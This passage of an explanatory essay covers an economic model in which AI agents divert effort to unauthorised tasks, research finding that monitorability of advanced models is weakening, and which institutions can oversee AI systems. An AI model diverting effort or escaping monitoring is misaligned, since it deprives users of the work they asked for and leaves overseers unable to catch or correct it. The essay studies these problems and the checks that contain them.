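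The more the agents divert in total, the more likely the common loss becomes. This lowers m, which makes useful work less rewarding to the agents but doesn't change their score on the unauthorised task, so they divert even more.

In an extension of the model, firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make diversion less rewarding. Suppose a common loss would cost each of 1,000 firms $1 million. If extra verification at one firm lowers the chance of that loss by one in 100,000, it saves that firm $10 on average and all the firms together $10,000. The firm therefore won't pay $500 for the verification if reducing this risk is the only benefit.

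In Pinter's model, firms can buy either too little verification or too much. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, so the firms try to hire more people and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, and some of the diversion returns. Each firm ignores this effect too, which by itself leads firms to buy too much verification. Pinter finds that this effect can be larger or smaller than the one that leads them to buy too little.

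Pinter proves that, in an economy with a single sector, people would be better off overall if all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification. The agents would have less capacity but would divert less of it, so useful output would stay about the same while the common risk fell. The proof covers only a small shift, so it doesn't show how large the shift should be in practice.

The size of the common risk is also very uncertain. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates implied a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss, but two of their 36 scenarios implied chances of 68% and 83%. Answers from AI models are a weak basis for measuring AI risk, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

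A user who trusts an agent's work is in much the same position as one of Pinter's firms. Each user who stops checking saves time but may add a little to a shared danger. Better calibration doesn't change that, because a user may know the exact risk and still gain almost nothing from reducing it.

### What other institutions can check

The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three kinds of oversight: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A private user sees only their own small part of this. The table compares what other institutions could do if they had the necessary access and staff.

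| Institution | What it can check that a user can't | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, internal workings, thousands of test answers, misuse across accounts | Local facts, such as the sesame in the rye loaf |
| Deployer, such as a hospital | Results across all its patients, and what the system has permission to do | Faults it shares with other hospitals |
| Independent auditor | Random samples, and whether different companies' systems make the same errors | Changes after the audit, or records the developer withholds |
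| Insurer | Claims from many customers | Harm that has never happened before |

The developer is best placed to deal with a user who wants to do harm, because it can make the model refuse. It is also the only one of the four present from the beginning. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A model that gets out of control inside a laboratory could do damage before it has any customers, and warning users would not help. But developers also have a commercial reason to release products quickly, so it matters that somebody else can inspect their tests.

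Expert monitoring can get harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people or other AI systems catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties were weakening in advanced models, some faster than they had expected. So a company can't assume that its monitoring will catch whatever its users miss.

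A deployer can do much that its staff can't do individually. A hospital can count the sepsis cases that its AI system missed, and it can allow the system to suggest drugs but never order them. An auditor can also test several hospitals' systems on the same difficult cases to check whether they share a fault.

An insurer has money at stake, so it has a reason to charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. It may notice that 40 bakeries made the same labelling mistake after using the same chatbot. But this incentive is weaker for disasters that would cost more than the insurer can pay. Suppose an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, which is an expected $1 million a year. An insurer with $2 billion can't pay out more than $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200,000 a year. Its premium would reflect only a fifth of the expected damage,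 and the people harmed would bear the rest.
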